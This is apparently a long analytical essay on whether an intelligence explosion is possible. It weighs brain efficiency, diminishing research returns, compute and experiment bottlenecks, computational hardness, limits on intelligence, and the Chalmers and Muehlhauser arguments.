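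Engineers could avoid this loss by putting a tiny voltage converter in front of each transistor, or by inventing switches that work at a millivolt. Byrnes thinks some of these ideas are physically sound but extremely hard to turn into commercial chips. He also explains that Cannell's figure matches real chips because the standard formula for charging a wire to 500 millivolts gives roughly the same answer, so the match doesn't show that the tile model is right.

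Another forum user, spxtr, gave a commercially available coaxial cable as a counterexample. A 100-metre length loses about nine tenths of a 5-gigahertz signal as heat, but could still carry 160 billion bits per second. It would use about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times less than Cannell's lower figure. This shows that no general law requires as much energy as Cannell calculated, but the cable is far too thick to fit on a chip, so it doesn't show that chip wires could do as well.

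These arguments came out of a prize for checking Cannell's essay. The organiser had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, but in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* he wrote that he had become much more sceptical and thought the tile model was probably invalid. He still found many of Cannell's points about trade-offs in brain design sensible. He describes himself as a layman, so his verdict carries less weight than the arguments.

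Whether synapses operate near physical limits is still disputed. One commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* asked how the brain could be near any limit when each signal across a synapse takes about 10,000 molecules, which the cell then has to pump back. Cannell's answer is that a precise analogue multiplication requires that many. This holds only if the synapse needs that precision and no other method could get the same result with less energy. A comment on the prize announcement adds that Open Philanthropy's estimates measure how much computation a machine would need to do the brain's tasks. The brain itself may perform a different amount, so dividing those estimates by its 20 watts does not reliably show how efficient it is.

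According to Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better*, the axons of human nerve cells may already be about as thin as physics allows. This would limit what better genes could achieve, but the wires in chips are much thinner than axons.

### What an efficient brain would leave open

If Cannell is right that no practical machine can think with much less energy than a brain, a machine could still think faster by using more energy. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that transistors switch billions of times a second while neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if imitating one firing took 1,000 switching steps in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. By Cannell's figures, an artificial brain at that speed would use about 100 kilowatts. One large data centre could power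 thousands of them.

Others in the debate suggested making more chips. Cannell replied in 2023 that this would take time, since Nvidia did not yet make a million of its best chips a year. SIJ estimates that Nvidia sold about two million H100s in 2024. Even if brains are efficient, chip production can keep growing.

Cannell expects that machines could eventually match the brain's power use of 10 watts, and that the world's near-future power supply could then run up to a trillion human-sized minds, more than 100 times the number of people alive today. So even if brains were as efficient as physics allows, a civilisation could still have an intelligence explosion unless it lacked the energy or materials to run many more minds than its biological population.

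## Diminishing returns, slow experiments and unsolvable problems

A self-improvement loop can stall long before it reaches any physical limit. Researchers may run out of easy ideas, lack the computers to test new ones, have to wait for slow experiments, or face problems that no mind can solve efficiently.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish are easy to catch and each later one takes longer. In the 1950s, every billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent on drug research produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved, but in the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

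Thorstad accepts that AI researchers could have better memories than people and learn faster. But he argues that easy discoveries run out because of the nature of the problem, no matter who works on it. Even a slight decline in productivity would add up over many rounds of self-improvement.

The usual reply is that each gain in AI research also adds researchers, because more copies of a more efficient program can be run. Drug companies, by contrast, have to pay for every extra scientist, because a better drug can't do drug research.

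Thorstad's own example of computer chips shows that extra research can make up for harder problems. Keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Each doubling of research still produced about five doublings of transistors, in line with the high returns that Davidson and colleagues report for chips.

The margin is smaller for AI software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of returns between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If returns stayed at that level after AI took over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

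Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI must raise the productivity of AI research for acceleration to sustain itself while people still do part of the work. They measure capability with an index that combines many tests, and estimate that each one-point rise must make research at least 15 per cent more productive. Since companies began using coding agents, each point has raised productivity by about 9 per cent, though this gain seems to be increasing.

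Thorstad could answer that all these estimates come from a short stretch of history, an objection he makes to Chalmers. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by arguing that a small difference in ability between Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, and an average person led to a large difference in what each could design. Thorstad replies that Turing worked when the field was new and easy discoveries were plentiful. Turing's example also concerns skill at design, and many people more intelligent than him could not have designed a computer.

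Past growth can be a poor guide to future growth. A well-known model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if its growth continued to accelerate. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) points out that diminishing gains can still add up without limit, as they do in one of Ord's examples. But such gains add up too slowly to count as an explosion unless the improvement passes become extremely short.

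Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, in which exponential growth in computation produced only linear gains. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He asks his opponents for a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially.

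One partial answer is that AI is becoming more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. This shows that the number of AI workers can grow exponentially, but not that each one becomes cleverer at the same rate.

Thorstad argues that the claim of such fast and lasting growth is extraordinary, and that its supporters have not given strong enough evidence for it. He does not claim that an explosion is physically impossible. His argument is a good reason to doubt confident forecasts of an explosion, but a much weaker reason to think that a world could never have one.

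### Research that needs computers

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. If AI labour grew a thousandfold while the number of computers stayed the same, most of the new researchers might be waiting to use them.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace computing. The table shows what a thousandfold increase in labour would achieve for different values of σ, assuming that computing stays fixed and that each accounts for half of the cost at the start.

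| σ | Increase in research effort from 1,000 times the labour | Greatest increase from any amount of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 0.7 | 4.5 times | 5 times |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 330 times | No limit |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that better software could then cause an explosion by itself only if ideas became easier to find as research went on, which they consider fairly implausible. When σ is above 1, the usual condition for an explosion applies, which is that the returns parameter must exceed 1.

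To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company can easily substitute computing for researchers, it should respond by using much more computing per employee. The companies did so, and Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest model because small ones might not show what works at full size. Since the models kept growing, each such experiment became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. With this assumption, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless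 without extra experiments.

We cannot tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. They took this ratio from a report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. As they acknowledge, using a fixed ratio means the number of large experiments never changes in their data, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. The data also come from a time when people did nearly all the research.

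Much depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If researchers could learn as much from a model a thousandth of the size, the same computers could run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A fixed improvement of this kind would raise the limit on useful experiments once, and AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting from small experiments to keep raising it. Chan and colleagues say that some predictions from very small models already work, but that nobody knows whether the computing needed for experiments has to grow with the largest models.

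Evidence from elsewhere in the economy is no more decisive. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI, which noted that there was no good estimate of σ for AI research and pointed to American manufacturing, where σ between machines and workers is about 0.7. By the table, this would limit the gain to about five times. But a researcher may be able to make up for a missing experiment by choosing a better one, which is more than a factory worker can usually do about a missing machine.

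*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes a middle position. Labour accounts for about 70 per cent of research spending in the United States, which suggests that doubling the amount of thinking multiplies research effort by 2^0.7, an increase of 62 per cent. This amounts to setting σ at 1, so there is no ceiling, but the feedback loop is weaker. A returns parameter of 1.2 would fall to 0.84, and progress would slow instead of accelerating.

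The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so its conditions for an explosion cover only how far AI can replace human researchers. Hutter considered a simulated society that could improve its software but never add computing power, and he thought an intelligence explosion was implausible there.

A civilisation can build more computers, but this takes time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the time for a major chip factory upgrade at about two years. Meta's planned Hyperion data centre, which will use more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years. A shortage of computing power might therefore delay software research for years, at least until robots could build faster than people.

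Data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own successful attempts because a computer can check the results. AI research largely shares this advantage. Biology often lacks it because checking a result requires an experiment on living things.

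### Experiments that take a fixed time

Some experiments take as long as the process they study. To find out whether a drug prevents a disease for twenty years, doctors may have to wait twenty years. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) compares this to pregnancy, which nine women cannot complete in one month.

Loosemore and Goertzel still doubt that slow experiments would prevent an explosion. An experimenter who had to wait for a silicon crystal to grow might find a much smaller experiment that gave the same information sooner. They add that companies complain about the cost and shortage of good researchers, not that nature is too slow. If a shortage of scientists now limits research, it would be a strange coincidence for experiments to already be as fast as they could be.

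This argument makes some speedup likely but gives little indication of how much. Even if experiments are ten times slower than necessary, a thousandfold increase in the speed of research would still be out of reach. Companies also choose projects they can finish in a reasonable time, so they may have given up on the slowest questions instead of complaining about them.

Simulation can replace an experiment when scientists know the relevant laws, know the starting conditions and can do the calculation. In materials science, the calculation is often too large to do. An exact quantum description of 50 interacting particles, each with two possible states, takes about 10¹⁵ numbers. For 300 particles it takes about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Approximations work well for many materials, and quantum computers could handle some of the others.

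Biology more often fails on the second point. Simulating a cell requires knowing which molecules it contains, where they are and how they react, and much of this has never been measured. A more intelligent mind could learn more from existing measurements, but it could not deduce facts those measurements have no bearing on.

A laboratory can also run many slow experiments at once. With a thousand test rigs, it can finish year-long tests of a thousand alloys in one year. This stops working when the laboratory needs the result of each experiment to choose the next. Suppose a problem needs ten year-long experiments in a row, and each has ten possible results that call for different next steps. To avoid waiting for results, the laboratory would have to cover every possible sequence by running about a billion experiments at once. Even that would not help if a later experiment used a material grown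 in an earlier one.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a fixed lag of a few years between research and its results would delay rapid technological progress but not prevent it. This is right if the lag occurs only once, as when a stream of new designs all go through trials of the same length. The lag is more serious if each improvement must finish its trial before it can contribute to the next, because the delays add up. With one-year trials, ten successive improvements would take at least ten years. If each improvement tripled the researchers' ability, they would be about 59,000 times as capable by the end, so a one-year lag need not rule out an explosion. A 25-year lag, as with human children, comes much closer to ruling one out.

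Slow physical experiments therefore matter least for AI software and most for changes to living brains.

### Problems that no mind can solve quickly

Mathematicians have proved that some problems have no general solution, however intelligent the solver. In 1936 Turing showed that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

Other problems have solutions that take too long to find. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every case quickly as the list grows. This would follow from the unproved conjecture that P does not equal NP. Several problems in chip design are at least as hard in this sense.

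Faster computers help very little with the worst cases. If a problem with n parts takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer a trillion times faster can handle only 40 more parts in the same time. The computer scientist Toby Walsh used limits of this kind as one of six arguments against a singularity. Yampolskiy, who had made much the same argument, later replied that solvable problems exist at every level of difficulty and that a superintelligence doesn't need to solve the unsolvable ones.

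There are more specific reasons why a proof of hardness does not cap useful intelligence:

- The proof concerns the worst cases, and the cases that matter in practice are often much easier. In 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points in a problem that came from chip manufacture.
- A good answer is often nearly as useful as the best one. A chip with wires 1 per cent longer than necessary is still a good chip, and many hard problems have fast methods that come this close.
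- Human brains face the same mathematical limits and can still do science. The limits apply equally to a dog and a physicist, so they leave room for very large differences in ability.

Yampolskiy is too optimistic in suggesting that new kinds of computer, such as quantum computers, would avoid most of these limits. Quantum computers are much faster at some tasks, but nobody has found a way for them to solve the travelling salesman problem quickly in every case, and they cannot determine for every program whether it will stop.

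The loop could still weaken into what Yudkowsky calls a fizzle if each better design for a mind took exponentially more work to find than the last. Whether this happens depends on how hard it is to design minds in particular, which no general theorem establishes. The estimates of returns on AI research suggest that the difficulty has not grown that fast so far.

Chaotic systems, such as the weather, are hard to predict for another reason. Tiny differences in them grow exponentially. Suppose that errors in a forecast double every two days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would then add about 20 days of useful forecasts, because the errors could double about ten more times. Measurements a million times more accurate would add only about 40 days. Real forecasts would gain less, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster. This is partly why Thorstad's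 sources found only linear gains in weather forecasting.

But people can cope with a system they can't predict. A builder can put up a roof without knowing when it will rain, and a pilot can correct for each gust. The averages of a chaotic system may also be predictable when the details are not, which is why climate is easier to forecast than next month's weather. Chaos would matter to the amplification loop only if improving a mind required a long and exact forecast. AI developers don't need one, because they can train a model and test it.

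### Sandberg's list of limiting factors

After a workshop on intelligence explosions, the researcher Anders Sandberg asked an email list what would most limit how fast intelligence could amplify itself, and suggested seven factors. Loosemore and Goertzel wrote their article as a reply.

| Sandberg's factor | Loosemore and Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| Economic growth rate | AI at the human level would transform the economy, so the earlier growth rate would not matter. |
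| Availability of investment | Companies and rival governments would pay whatever was necessary. |
| Gathering information from experiments | More and better scientists would find faster methods. |
| Complexity of software | An AI could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware. |
| Demand for hardware | If the first AI needed a supercomputer, there would be few copies and a slow start, but falling costs would remove the obstacle. |
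| Bandwidth | Researchers can divide up the work, so they need little communication. A single mind could run much faster before its internal connections held it back. |
| Delays from the speed of light | Nerve signals are so slow that an electronic brain could run 1,000 times faster before these delays became serious. |

Their answer on investment has held up best. In 2011 they called investment in general AI noticeably weak and expected this to change. According to Chan and colleagues, the leading AI companies now invest more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

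Several of the other answers depend on faster hardware. If software proves too complex, the AI improves its chips, and if a mind's connections become a bottleneck, its clock speed can rise first. But better chips need factories and physical experiments, so slow experiments could weaken more than one answer. Sandberg said his list was incomplete, and it leaves out Thorstad's main objection, that ideas become harder to find.

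Loosemore and Goertzel also set a fairly low bar. They assume an AI that can already understand its own design as well as an expert, and ask only whether it could become 100 to 1,000 times more capable. They would call this an explosion of sorts even if it took a century.

### Where an explosion might stop

Ord lists six ceilings that an intelligence explosion could reach:

1. Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn facts. It could lose an unfair game, and it might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other minds.
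2. A mind can do only so much with given resources. The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding to the others would be slow.
3. A type of hardware has limits. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
4. A type of algorithm has limits. The best possible neural network may make much worse use of its computation than some other kind of program would.
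5. Training data may lack information about some subjects, especially knowledge that people rarely put into words.
6. The first system may have flaws in its design that stop its progress before it reaches any of the other limits.

Ord warns that an explosion could stop well before the first of these ceilings, and that different explosions might therefore end at different levels. Growth could also stop because a system became too large or complicated to improve further. Writers on the subject sometimes assume instead that an explosion would continue to the first ceiling and produce an almost perfect reasoner.

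Only the first two ceilings apply regardless of the technology a civilisation uses. The rest depend on its choice of chips, algorithms, data or first design, which it could later change. Changing might be difficult if every small alteration to the existing design made it worse and a much better design required starting again. A civilisation might keep such a design for a long time, but with unlimited time it could try others.

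An AI system can also reach the limit of one measure while its other abilities lag behind. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make today's kind of AI good at everything, because it learns best where a computer can score the answers. A system could become perfect at such tasks and still be worse than people at tasks where success is hard to judge. If designing better minds required one of these hard-to-judge tasks, the self-improvement loop would depend on how well the task could be done.

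### Whether intelligence has an upper bound

Hutter asks whether intelligence has a maximum. He uses a formal definition that he considers the most comprehensive so far, in which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score is its average performance over every environment that a computer could produce, weighted toward simpler ones. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and the highest belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed and chooses the action with the best expected result.

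Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need infinite computation. Real agents could keep getting closer to its score but never reach it. Taken at face value, this limit rules out an intelligence explosion, since an agent that scores 0.5 can never double its score.

The conclusion depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Hutter shows that a score I can be replaced by 1/(1 − I), which ranks all agents in the same order but rises to infinity as I approaches 1. He doubts that the new scale is better for a game like chess, where a program that scores 0.001 more than another is only slightly better. But he thinks that in a richer world, a tiny advantage might decide which agent survives or gains power.

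A gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step can let an agent complete long projects that were practically impossible for it before. Suppose that a project has 1,000 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right will finish about one project in 23,000. At 99.9 per cent it will finish about 37 per cent of projects, and at 99.99 per cent about 90 per cent.

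So an upper bound on a score would prevent an explosion only if the first species able to do science were already so close to the maximum that further gains made little practical difference. Hutter notes that behaviour once dismissed as irrational often turns out to suit people's actual goals, so humans may be nearer the maximum than they seem. But he sees no good argument that they should be close even to the limit for biological minds.

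## The argument that any world with technological intelligence permits an explosion

A shortage of energy, easy ideas or fast experiments can slow the amplification loop or stop it early. But according to one general argument, the loop is possible wherever minds are physical and science keeps advancing. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked whether the Greek philosopher Democritus could have predicted an intelligence explosion. Democritus taught that everything, including the mind, consists of atoms moving in empty space. Muehlhauser thought this was nearly enough to predict an explosion, because one "follows from physicalism and scientific progress and not much else".

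Physicalism is the view that minds are wholly the product of physical processes. If intelligence comes from mechanisms in the body, scientists who keep making progress should eventually understand those mechanisms. People who understood them could improve them, then use their improved intelligence to improve them again. Greek doctors were already tracing nerves in the early third century BC. Muehlhauser suspected that the Greeks missed the possibility of such repeated improvement mainly because they couldn't imagine intelligence running on a faster material outside the skull.

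If he is right, the same reasoning should apply to any species that does science, whatever its planet or laws of physics, as long as its minds are physical. An explosion would then be possible in every such world.

Muehlhauser compared the idea to natural selection, which also looks obvious in hindsight, but the comparison partly counts against him. Empedocles had already suggested that badly formed creatures died out while well-formed ones survived, and Aristotle considered the idea and rejected it. Showing that selection explains most of the variety of life, and not just small changes within a species, was harder and took until Darwin. It required fossils, comparisons of anatomy and the discovery that the Earth is very old. Similarly, showing that minds could improve minds far enough and fast enough for an explosion is much harder than seeing that they might improve them at all.

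### Four premises

Muehlhauser gave only a sketch. Written out in full, the argument needs at least four premises about a technological species:

1. Its minds are physical mechanisms.
2. It can learn to alter these mechanisms, or to build others that do the same work.
3. Its minds are not the best possible.
4. Better minds are better at improving minds.

The first three premises suggest that the species could produce a mind better than its own. The fourth implies that this mind could do the next round of work better than its makers did. A war or a ban on research would not refute the argument, which concerns only what the species could do.

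Muehlhauser was more cautious in *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon 2012), which claimed only "a good chance" that human-level AI would lead to vastly superhuman AI through an explosion.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers's 2010 argument has a similar structure but is about AI. Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that, "absent defeaters", AI will exist within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+.

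A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers includes disasters, disinclination, active prevention and shortages of resources, though he notes that a severe shortage might mean the systems never had the ability. A critic of one of his talks complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that he never defined AI, AI+ or AI++ and that he protected every premise with an exception for defeaters. The published paper defines the terms, and it doesn't count everything that might prevent an explosion as a defeater. For example, if better minds were impossible, the argument would be wrong.

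The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on the proportionality thesis, that a more intelligent designer can design proportionally more intelligent systems. If each designer can make a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, capability rises a hundredfold in 49 steps. The thesis needs to hold only for one kind of system over those 49 steps. But if the gains halved each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21 per cent.

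Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't require a general measure of intelligence. It requires an ability, such as skill at programming, that helps its owner create systems with more of the same ability. Increases in that ability must also come with increases in others, such as skill at science. Otherwise, the explosion might be limited mostly to programming ability.

Chalmers names three structural obstacles, each a problem for one of the premises above. If human minds are near the upper limit of intelligence, premise 3 fails, at least in any useful form. If better minds are possible but humans can't create them, which he calls a failure of takeoff, premise 2 fails. The third obstacle, diminishing returns, would leave premise 4 true but too weak to imply an explosion.

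### Physical minds and universal computation

Premise 1 has good support on Earth. As Chalmers points out, every organ of the body appears to be a machine whose parts follow physical laws, and there is little evidence that the brain is an exception. He doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

The premise doesn't require minds to be computer programs. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain uses quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers replies that if Penrose is right, engineers might build artificial systems that use the same processes. These systems might be harder to copy than programs, but people could still try to improve them.

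Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine can carry out any step-by-step calculation, given the right program and enough time and memory. This ability is called universal computation. If the brain follows laws that a computer can calculate, a universal machine could in principle simulate it, whether the machine used silicon chips, gears or pencil and paper.

A computation that is possible in principle may still take too much time or too many resources to carry out. If a second of brain activity takes 10¹⁸ operations, as in the simpler emulations described earlier, someone doing one operation per second with pencil and paper would need about 32 billion years to simulate it, more than twice the age of the universe. Universal computation shows that a computer is the right kind of machine to run a mind, but it doesn't show that any planet has the energy, materials or time to build one big enough,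 or that anyone could find the right program.

It also does not show that all universal machines are equally intelligent. The computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary AI could never lead to AI++ because a machine of one computational class cannot create a machine of a higher class. Chalmers answered that intelligence can vary greatly within a single class. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same class, despite enormous differences in intelligence.

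Brains are better evidence of the resources a mind needs. They use little power and grow from ordinary food, so our laws of physics clearly allow human-level minds to run on modest resources. We still don't know what it would take to find a better design.

### Understanding minds and altering them

Muehlhauser moved quickly from understanding intelligence to improving it, but people can understand something without being able to improve it. Astronomers understand a good deal about how the sun works but can't improve it. Biologists traced sickle-cell disease to a faulty protein in 1949, but regulators didn't approve a gene-editing treatment for it until 2023.

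A species also needs a method of making minds that is what Chalmers calls extendible, meaning that its users can easily improve it to produce more intelligent minds. Every species can make minds by reproducing, but reproducing more skilfully does not produce more intelligent offspring. Brain emulation is not extendible either, because once a copy is accurate, making it more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Machine learning is a better candidate, since developers can usually improve the learning method or train for longer.

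But people can alter things they don't understand. Breeders changed dogs and wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. The engineer Igor Aleksander objected to Chalmers that designing a mind cleverer than a human would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that emulation, machine learning and artificial evolution could all produce intelligence without it. Premise 2 therefore requires less scientific understanding than Muehlhauser assumed, though it still requires a method that works.

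### What evolution shows about the difficulty

Evolution offers some evidence that such methods exist. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it too. Chalmers uses this as a secondary argument for AI.

The difficulty is that every civilisation will find that evolution produced its ancestors, however unlikely that was. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) contrasts the possibility that most planets with life develop human-level intelligence with the possibility that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. People on a successful planet would see the same basic fact in both cases, that intelligence evolved there.

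Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this observation selection effect. Suppose a coin toss decides whether ten or 1,000 people exist, each in a numbered room, and one of them wakes in room 7.

- Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random choice from everyone who exists. A room number of ten or less is certain if there are ten people, but has only a 1 in 100 chance if there are 1,000. The person should therefore be about 99 per cent sure that there are only ten.
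- The self-indication assumption adds that a person's existence is evidence for a larger population. This favours 1,000 people by 100 to 1, which exactly cancels the evidence from the room number and leaves the two outcomes equally likely.

The self-indication assumption favours the view that intelligence evolves easily so strongly that hardly any physical evidence could outweigh it. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that people may object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that humans evolved does not settle whether intelligence evolves easily, and the details of Earth's history matter.

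Some kinds of intelligence evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. A selection effect can explain why intelligence evolved in our ancestors, but not why it evolved in crows.

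These cases don't rule out a hard step in the evolution of human intelligence. All of these animals inherited a nervous system, which evolved only once, and Shulman notes in a set of slides that their common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible brain. The hard step may instead be the one from an ape's or crow's intelligence to a human's. No other living species has made that step, though humans might have prevented it by occupying the niche first.

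The timing of evolution gives some evidence about this last possibility. A step is hard if it would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. Earth should remain habitable for roughly another billion years. If intelligence needed seven hard steps in a row, only about 21 per cent of the planets that completed them would have finished as early as Earth did. With 20 hard steps, only about 1 per cent would have. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there were probably few hard steps in all, and at most one in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

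This last period matters most for an intelligence explosion, because a species that wants better minds already has working brains to copy and alter, and doesn't have to repeat the origin of life or of nerve cells. The lack of many hard steps in this period fits Yudkowsky's argument that brains did not become much harder to improve as humans evolved. But all of this evidence comes from intelligence below the human level, and the next improvements could be harder.

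Engineers could also try to repeat the search on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that all the animals alive at one time have perhaps 10²⁵ neurons. They calculate that simulating these neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, although their inputs give a lower end nearer 10³⁴. Erdil and Besiroglu think 10⁴⁰ FLOP a year is feasible for the whole Earth. At that rate, the simulation would take about 30 years using the 10³⁴ estimate and about 300 billion years using the 10⁴⁴ estimate.

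Engineers could greatly shorten the search by selecting only for intelligence and ignoring traits such as resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom say that this could reduce the computation required by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to tell which. A reduction of 10 orders of magnitude would cut the 300 billion years to about 30, while a reduction of 5 would leave three million. So evolution shows that a search can find intelligence, but not that a civilisation could have enough computing power to run one.

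### Room above the first technological species

Premise 3 is the easiest to defend. People differ in intelligence, so most people are less intelligent than human biology allows. Since nobody carries every helpful genetic variant, even the most intelligent person who has ever lived was probably below that limit.

A second argument applies to other species too. If intelligence rises gradually in some lineage, and civilisation starts soon after it passes the necessary level, the first species to build a civilisation should be only slightly above that level. Human history fits this. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over three million years. At that average rate, brains would have grown by less than half a per cent in the 12,000 years or so since farming began, so evolution had almost no time to make people cleverer between the first farms and the first computers.

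There could be exceptions, because a species might evolve enough intelligence for civilisation before it meets the other requirements. Dolphins, for example, are clever but have no hands. If an animal like a dolphin grew steadily more intelligent for 100 million years and only then moved onto land and evolved hands, it might start its first civilisation with far more than the minimum intelligence needed. It would have less room for improvement than humans do, though it would still be surprising if it had reached the maximum.

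Even Drew McDermott, a computer scientist who doubted that AI++ is possible, thought it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible. Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if the two were even close. The number of possible minds is vast, and evolution has produced few of them. He argues that even if the quality of intelligence had a low limit, minds could still gain a great deal from speed and numbers.

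*We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (Miles, 2024), an article in the magazine Philosophy Now, takes the opposite view. It claims that evolved intelligence has a ceiling and that humans have reached it. Miles argues that cleverer animals are better at cheating, so their groups have to stay small, and small groups can't support writing, scholarship or a complex division of labour. In his account, humans escaped this limit through a change that he estimates happens in one in a billion species. Their groups then grew through shared culture, and natural selection had nothing left to act on that would make them cleverer. He infers that intelligent aliens would also have an average IQ of about 100.

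Parts of this argument are doubtful. Culture changes natural selection but doesn't necessarily end it. Shulman and Bostrom cite genetic research that found adaptive change in humans had recently sped up. It would also be a remarkable coincidence if every species became able to sustain a culture at the same IQ.

But even if Miles is right, his claim concerns only what minds reach "naturally". He allows that aliens might have much better technology than ours, and he warns about the dangers of advanced AI. A species can stop evolving greater intelligence without having reached the limit of what is possible. Miles's account also supports premise 3, because if intelligence stops rising as soon as it makes civilisation possible, every technological species should start near the minimum.

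### Whether better minds improve minds better

Good's argument can seem convincing just because of its form. Chalmers describes a teacher in an audience at Berkeley who tested this by applying the argument to teaching instead of intelligence. If we trained a superteacher who surpassed every existing teacher, that superteacher could train even better teachers, because training teachers is a kind of teaching. Those teachers would train better ones still, and the result should be a teaching explosion.

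No such explosion has happened, although people have trained teachers for centuries. Nobody knows how to train a superteacher, and a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. The pupils' brains also limit what any teacher can achieve. Good's argument is stronger on this last point, because a designer of minds can change the brain itself. But the parody shows that the form of the argument is not enough to prove its conclusion. Someone also has to show that gains in the particular ability carry over from one generation to the next.

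Chalmers thought the prospects for a full explosion might depend largely on this point, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 published replies to his paper focused on it. Thorstad later focused on it in the objections described in the previous section. The weak form of premise 4, that a better mind is at least somewhat better at this work, is hard to deny, but there is disagreement about how much better.

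### Allowed by physics but too expensive

The premises can also obscure practical difficulties, as the comparison with travel between galaxies shows. The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is about 2.5 million light years away, so a craft moving at a tenth of the speed of light would take 25 million years to get there. Accelerating a 1,000-tonne craft to that speed would take about 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules, roughly what humanity now uses in nine months. No physical law rules out the trip, but nobody knows how to build a machine that would still work after 25 million years, and people may never learn how.

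An intelligence explosion could be out of reach in the same way. The main difference is that a craft which breaks down halfway to Andromeda is worthless, while a mind only slightly better than its makers is immediately useful and can help fund and design the next improvement. The comparison works best if small improvements are impossible and a species must make one enormous leap before it gains anything.

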